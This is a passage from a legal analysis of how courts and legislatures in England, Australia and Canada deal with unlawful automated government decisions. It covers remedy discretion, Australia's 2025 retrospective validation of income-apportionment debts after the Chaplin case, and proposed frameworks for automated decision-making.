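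The claimants' lawyers thought nurses could go back to using their discretion. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that this option was rejected in an email to the state's Medicaid director. The state eventually adopted a new rule that took effect on 1 October 2018, and the judge lifted the ban. The Arkansas Supreme Court then dismissed the Department's appeal in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) because there was nothing left to decide.

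Having a nurse approve each of the algorithm's results could not have fixed this defect, because the public had lost its chance to comment on a rule for the whole programme. Only a new rule-making process could restore that chance. The claimants gained time and an opportunity to comment, but no guarantee of more hours.

### When a court leaves the decision standing

A court that finds an error sometimes grants no remedy because the result would have been the same without the error. An agency may therefore want a reviewer to testify that a human would have agreed with the program.

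Section 31(2A) of England's Senior Courts Act 1981, which Parliament added in 2015, requires the High Court to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. The court may make an exception for reasons of exceptional public interest. In *Gathercole* (2020), Suffolk council approved a new primary school near a military airbase without properly considering how aircraft noise would affect children with disabilities. The council had breached its equality duty, but the Court of Appeal refused a remedy because the council would very probably have approved the school anyway. The approval stood, although the court did not hold that the council had acted lawfully.

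The Australian test differs in both threshold and effect. In *LPDT* (2024), a tribunal misapplied a ministerial direction when it refused to restore the visa of a man with a criminal record. The High Court asked whether the decision could realistically have been different without the error. It could have been, so the man won. If the decision could not realistically have been different, the error is usually not jurisdictional, and the decision was valid all along. In *Hossain* (2018), a tribunal misunderstood one visa condition, but its decision was valid because the applicant also failed another condition by owing the government money.

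Suppose again that Mrs Pell took home $700 a week and really had been overpaid $1,200. The program sent the demand in March without hearing from her, and in June a reviewer confirmed the figure from her payslips. The Act allowed only one answer, so the agency has a good argument under either test that a hearing would have made no difference to the debt. That argument depends more on the payslips than on the reviewer's agreement. In Australia the agency might still lose if it had no deeming provision. Under the materiality test, a decision can survive a harmless error in exercising a power, but it is doubtful that the test can help the agency when nobody with the power exercised it.

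The refusal to write off the debt is much harder to uphold. If the reviewer testified that she would have refused in March too, an English judge would treat her evidence cautiously. In *Logan* (2015), the High Court thought that evidence of what would have been decided should normally come from material that existed at the time, not from a decision-maker's later speculation. Records showing that delegates had refused nearly everyone in Mrs Pell's position would be more persuasive. In Australia, even honest and convincing testimony might not be enough, because another delegate could realistically have written off the debt.

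If Mrs Pell took home $580, neither test helps the agency, because she owed nothing.

Section 31(2A) concerns only the outcome for the claimant. This is a problem when a program has made the same error in thousands of cases, because the only person who sued may be someone who would have lost anyway. A judge could treat the other cases as a matter of exceptional public interest and grant a declaration.

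### Quashing for the future only

Since 2022, section 29A of the Senior Courts Act has also let English courts delay a quashing order or limit its effect on the past. This comes closer to making an unlawful decision lawful.

Delaying a court order mostly gives the agency time to act. If a judge rules in June that a benefits rule is unlawful but suspends the order until December, the agency has six months to replace the rule. Once the order takes effect, it normally applies to earlier cases as well.

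An order that applies only to the future is more drastic. The Act then treats the rule's past operation as if the defect had never affected its validity. Someone who received a demand from the program in March under the unlawful rule therefore could not challenge it on that ground, even though no official had ever looked at it. Opponents of the 2022 legislation objected that people who had paid an unlawful charge might be unable to recover it. If the Court of Appeal had been able to quash the universal credit rule only for the future, and had done so, JN would probably have received nothing.

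Human review can influence whether a court makes such an order, because the court must consider what the agency has done or promised to do about the problem. The court can also attach conditions. An agency that promised to have officials reconsider every past demand and refund the false ones would have a reasonable case for more time. That promise would be a poor reason to validate the demands, since officials would be reconsidering them because some were wrong.

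Sales is sympathetic to agencies on this point. He asks how a court should deal with many earlier unlawful decisions without overburdening the agency. Judges have said that the law must be obeyed even if chaos follows, but he found it difficult to identify a case in which a court granted a remedy it expected to cause chaos. He suggests that courts design orders that do justice between the parties, give the agency time to act and do not force it to scrap an "expensive and generally effective AI system".

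There is precedent for giving the government time to comply. In April 2018 the High Court found part of Britain's surveillance legislation incompatible with EU law, but gave the government until 1 November to amend it. The court refused to disapply the legislation at once because doing so would cause chaos and damage the public interest.

Giving an agency time to repair its system is a modest concession compared with letting it keep money it took unlawfully. The administrative burden is a weak excuse when a program with fixed rules made the error, because the agency can usually find everyone affected in its records and correct the sums. Sales's concern has more force where the program prevented officials from exercising discretion. Officials would then have to consider each person's circumstances individually, perhaps years later, and could not rely on a database search to do it.

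## Can legislation supply the missing authority, before or after the event?

An English court can sometimes leave the past effects of an unlawful rule in place. A parliament can go further by changing the law so that past acts done without authority are treated as lawful, which is called retrospective validation. Australia's parliament did this in December 2025 for social security debts that officials had been miscalculating for about thirty years.

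### How officials divided a payslip

Until December 2020, Australian law generally counted a benefit recipient's wages in the fortnight in which the person earned them. But many payslips covered days in two benefit fortnights and did not show which days the person had worked. Officials therefore spread the pay evenly over every day in the pay period, a practice called income apportionment.

The Department of Social Services' *Validation of the historical use of income apportionment*, a guide for officials, gives the example of a student who earned $700 in two weeks at a café, or $50 a day. Twelve of those days fell in one benefit fortnight and two in another, so Centrelink counted $600 in the first and $100 in the second.

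Suppose that the student's benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $200, and that the student has no other earnings.

| | Income in first fortnight | Income in second fortnight | Total benefit due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apportioned | $600 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Actual, if the student worked in both | $400 | $300 | $1,050 |
| Actual, if the student worked only in the first | $700 | $0 | $950 |

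A student whom Centrelink had correctly paid $1,050 would appear to owe $50, and one correctly paid $950 would appear to have been underpaid. These errors were much smaller than Robodebt's because officials were spreading two weeks' pay rather than a year's, but the law did not allow the method.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman made the problem public in August 2023. According to the Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025), agencies had known about it since a Senate hearing in October 2020 and several tribunal decisions in early 2021. Officials could not tell senators when the practice had begun or why. Ministers called it "a genuine misinterpretation of the law" in the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*.

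Human review had mostly missed the mistake. Services Australia sampled old cases and found 109 tribunal decisions about employment income, 87 of which relied on apportionment. The tribunal members were supposed to decide afresh what was correct, but they generally used the same wrong method as the officials. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that the practice may have affected 5.5 million debts, worth $4.4 billion and held by about three million people.

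### Matthew Chaplin's payslips

Matthew Chaplin received youth allowance in 2014 and 2015 while working casually at a grocery store. He reported his pay after tax when he should have reported it before tax, though nobody suggested he meant to mislead. In October 2019 the department demanded $911.98, which Centrelink had calculated by apportionment, according to Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026).

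His employer paid him every Thursday for the previous Monday to Sunday, and his benefit fortnights also began on a Thursday, so in alternate weeks three of the seven days fell in one fortnight and four in the next. His payslips showed only the week's total hours, and no better records survived.

Mr Chaplin argued that the department could not count wages at all if it did not know when he had earned them. The Secretary wanted to count them in the fortnight he received them, which would make his total debt $806.16. In July 2025 the Full Court of the Federal Court ruled against Mr Chaplin in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2025). Justices Thawley and Hespe held that an official could not ignore income a person was known to have received. They also noted that the law at the time "did not provide for apportioning income". In June 2026 the High Court unanimously dismissed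 his appeal and confirmed the Secretary's method, according to its summary of *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026).

So the courts upheld a debt but not the method behind the original demand. *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts* (Rudge and O'Donovan, 2026) discusses the case as a problem of gaps in evidence. The gap was narrower than in Robodebt. The department knew that Mr Chaplin had been overpaid and was unsure only of the fortnight, whereas Robodebt's averaged tax data could not show any overpayment.

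### What the validating Act did

The Full Court's ruling gave the government a lawful way to recalculate the old debts. Six weeks later, the government announced that it would validate the debts instead. The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* (2025) validated them from 5 December that year.

Section 1117, which the Act added to the social security legislation, provides that a past act is taken never to have been "invalid or ineffective merely because" officials apportioned income. The section covers decisions, demands and anything else done, for wages earned between July 1991 and December 2020. If the café student repaid a false debt of $50 in 2005, the law now treats that debt as valid from the start, without anyone having to look at the payslip again.

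In new calculations for the same years, officials must use the fortnight in which the person earned the wages, if they can identify it. If they cannot, they apportion the wages. They may use the method that the High Court endorsed only if they also cannot identify the pay period.

The word "merely" limits the validation to one error. If an official also misread the payslip, the person can still object to that. Suppose parliament passed a similar Act for the heating allowance, declaring that no demand was invalid merely because the agency counted income before tax. Mrs Pell could no longer challenge the demand over the tax mistake, even though she was entitled to every payment under the law in force when she received it. She could still object to the other four defects in the letter. Parliament could validate those defects too, but it would need broader wording.

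The Act excludes Robodebt, but the boundary of the exclusion is unclear. The Parliamentary Library thinks officials probably used apportionment for many Robodebt-era debts based on payslips. The exclusion might cover these debts as well, because it names the programmes that made up Robodebt and does not mention averaged tax data. Even when a payslip is accurate, an official can apportion the income on it unlawfully. Justice Murphy called such payslip-based debts validly determined in 2021, two years before this problem became public.

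### Constitutional limits

Australia's federal parliament can generally make laws that apply to past events. In *Duncan v ICAC* (2015), the High Court upheld a New South Wales Act that validated investigations by the state's anti-corruption commission, after the Court had ruled that the commission had narrower powers than it believed. A parliament may change the legal status of past acts, and courts must then apply the new law, but it may not tell a court how to decide a particular case.

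A second limit is that the federal parliament may acquire property only on "just terms". In *Georgiadis* (1994), the High Court held that a law abolishing an injured worker's existing right to sue a Commonwealth body for damages was an acquisition of property. Rights that exist only by statute are usually easier to change. In *Peverill*, decided the same year, the Court allowed parliament to retrospectively reduce Medicare benefits for a pathology test.

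This distinction probably explains section 1117C, which preserves claims based on an "accrued general law right", a right that comes from judge-made law and not from the social security legislation. A person who repaid an apportioned debt might sue in the Federal Court to recover money paid by mistake. Few will, because the median affected debt is only $330, according to ministers. The validation does apply when a person asks an official or tribunal to review the debt.

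The UK Parliament faces no constitutional limit of this kind when it validates past acts, but doing so may breach human rights law. In 2013 it validated penalties imposed on benefit claimants under unlawful regulations about unpaid work schemes. The Court of Appeal held in *Reilly (No 2)* (2016) that this violated the fair hearing rights of claimants who had already appealed. Such a ruling does not invalidate an Act, and the government did not change the law for those claimants until 2020.

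### Was validation fair?

The government's main argument was cost. The minister told parliament that recalculating potentially millions of debts by hand would take billions of dollars from other services and prolong people's uncertainty. Services Australia could not recalculate a third of the apportioned debts in its main sample, because the evidence was missing.

It recalculated 410 others. Of these, 264 fell, 119 rose and 12 stayed the same, and in 15 cases the government turned out to owe the person money. The median reduction was about $99. The reductions totalled about $51,000 and the increases about $21,000, so the method tended to favour the government.

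The Act also created a payment scheme, for which the minister announced these amounts:

| Original debt | Payment |
|---|---|
| Under $200 | The whole debt |
| $200 to $2,000 | $200 |
| $2,000 to $5,000 | $400 |
| Over $5,000 | $600 |

A $200 payment is fairly generous for someone with a typical small debt, since it is about twice the median reduction. Even people whose debts were too low can claim. But someone with five debts of $300 could receive $1,000, while someone with one debt of $15,000 could receive only $600. In a separate sample of tribunal cases, debts that were reduced fell by $608 on average, more than the maximum payment for a single debt. A person who accepts a payment also gives up any claim against the Commonwealth over apportionment. Anglicare Australia, a charity, worried that people on low incomes would feel they had no choice but to accept.

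The scheme covers only debts for periods from September 2003, while the validation goes back to 1991. The government said it chose that date because an amendment in 2003 made apportionment clearly unlawful for most payments. That is a weak reason to exclude earlier debts, because the government accepts that the method was also inconsistent with the law before then.

The government also argued that apportionment was reasonable because it went "largely unnoticed and unchallenged for decades". Most people had no way to notice it, because a letter demanding $330 would not have shown that the law required a different calculation. Even the tribunal seldom realised this.

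Validation is hardest to defend where apportionment affected a criminal case. The government contacted 159 people whose prosecutions apportionment had affected, and two people convicted in such cases were in custody in November 2023. The Commonwealth Ombudsman objected that the bill did not deal with wrongful prosecutions. Parliament could have excluded these cases, as it excluded Robodebt, without reopening millions of small debts.

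Validating unlawful decisions after the event also poses a wider risk to the rule of law, because an agency that expects parliament to do this has less reason to check the law before it writes software. The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 45, 2025-26* describes a series of bills responding to unlawful decisions by agencies, most but not all of which had acted unknowingly. The government could have waived the unpaid debts, as the Australian Council of Social Service recommended for the paused ones, without parliament declaring them valid, so validation mainly protected the money the government had already collected.

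### Australia's unfinished framework

Parliament can avoid much of this problem by authorising automated decisions in advance and setting conditions for them. Australia already has many deeming provisions, but few general rules about how agencies must use them.

In recommendation 17.1, the Robodebt royal commission asked the government to consider legislating a consistent framework for automation. It said people should have a clear route to review and a plain-language explanation of the system, and agencies should publish their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. In recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Publishing the rules might have exposed both Robodebt's averaging and the tax mistake in Mrs Pell's case, since anyone could have compared them with the Act.

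The government accepted both recommendations, but this did not commit it to legislate because they asked it only to consider reform. It consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 and received 41 submissions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. Respondents wanted human intervention at several stages, including to replace incorrect decisions. In July 2026 the government listed an automated decision-making framework among its AI safety priorities, according to Carolino's *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (2026). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General will lead the work.

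The government has sought wider authority to automate through a 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme. iTnews reports that the bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a "state of mind". Including a "state of mind" would directly address the problem in *Pintarich*, where the letter was not a decision because no official had reached a conclusion. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the bill lacked adequate safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review.

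Kate Chaney, the independent MP, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. In a speech reported in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, she said the government had still not implemented either recommendation. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would not itself authorise any automation, so an agency would still need another Act for that. It would forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. Agencies would have to assess risks beforehand, tell people about automated decisions and explain them, and make human override possible in high-risk cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman would audit the systems. OPAX records no vote on the bill.

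A power to override a decision is useful only if the person who holds it looks at the case. Chaney's earlier policy paper, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026), went further and proposed that, for high-risk uses, a human should have to check the decision as well as being allowed to change it. The paper also proposed that outside reviewers be able to remake a decision themselves, rather than only order the agency to run the tool again. That would have helped people with an unusual aged care classification, whose reviewers had to accept the algorithm's result.

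The bill would also cover programs that follow fixed rules, which the government's existing AI policy does not, according to the paper.

### A new line in the privacy policy

From 10 December 2026, Australian agencies and many companies must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use in decisions that could significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions these are (Gliddon and Pollock (2026), in *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*). This duty may apply even if a person makes the final decision (HopgoodGanim Lawyers, *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*). An agency therefore cannot avoid it by adding an official who clicks "approve", which is an advantage over the UK's safeguards, which cover only solely automated decisions.

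But a privacy policy is a general document, and Mrs Pell is unlikely to read it. According to LSJ, committees of the Law Society of New South Wales argued that organisations should also alert affected people promptly and in simple language. The duty should at least make agencies more open. In January, iTnews reports, the information regulator found that only four of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so.

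### Canada's four levels

Canada's Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees federal administration, issued the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire about its purpose, its data and the people it affects. The answers place the system at one of four levels, from little and easily reversed impact to very serious and irreversible impact.

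The system may decide without direct human involvement at the first two levels, but a human must make the final decision at the third and fourth. Testing and expert review also become more demanding at higher levels. A demand for $1,200, which the agency could later refund, might well stay at the second level, although $1,200 is a great deal of money to Mrs Pell. If the agency put it at the third, an officer would have to decide, but she could still approve the system's result without examining the case herself.

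The Directive binds federal departments as government policy. A department that ignores it answers to the Treasury Board, and the person affected cannot ordinarily sue for the breach alone. The Directive also cannot give a computer statutory power, because only legislation can do that. In *Baker*, however, Canada's Supreme Court treated ministerial guidelines as a useful indication of what was reasonable, and a claimant could use the Directive in the same way.

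### Which defects would remain?

The measures differ considerably in which of the five defects they would address.

| Measure | Nobody with authority decided | Wrong legal rule | Nobody exercised the discretion | Unfair procedure | Inadequate reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's validating Act | Leaves | Cures afterwards, for apportionment only | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 | Leave, unless the framework grants authority | Help to expose | Leave | Help through review | Help through explanation of the system |
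| Australia's disability insurance bill | Would prevent | Leaves | May prevent, by counting the computer's output as discretion | Leaves | Leaves |
| Chaney's bill | Leaves to other Acts | Would help to expose | Would largely prevent | Would help through notice and review | Would largely prevent |
| Australia's privacy-policy duty | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Helps people discover automation | Leaves |
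| Canada's Directive | Leaves | Helps to expose through testing | Helps where a human must decide | Helps through notice | Helps through explanation |

Of the defects, these measures address unfair procedure least directly. Telling Mrs Pell that a computer was involved would not let her see her employer's wage record, so a framework should also require agencies to send people the evidence before deciding.
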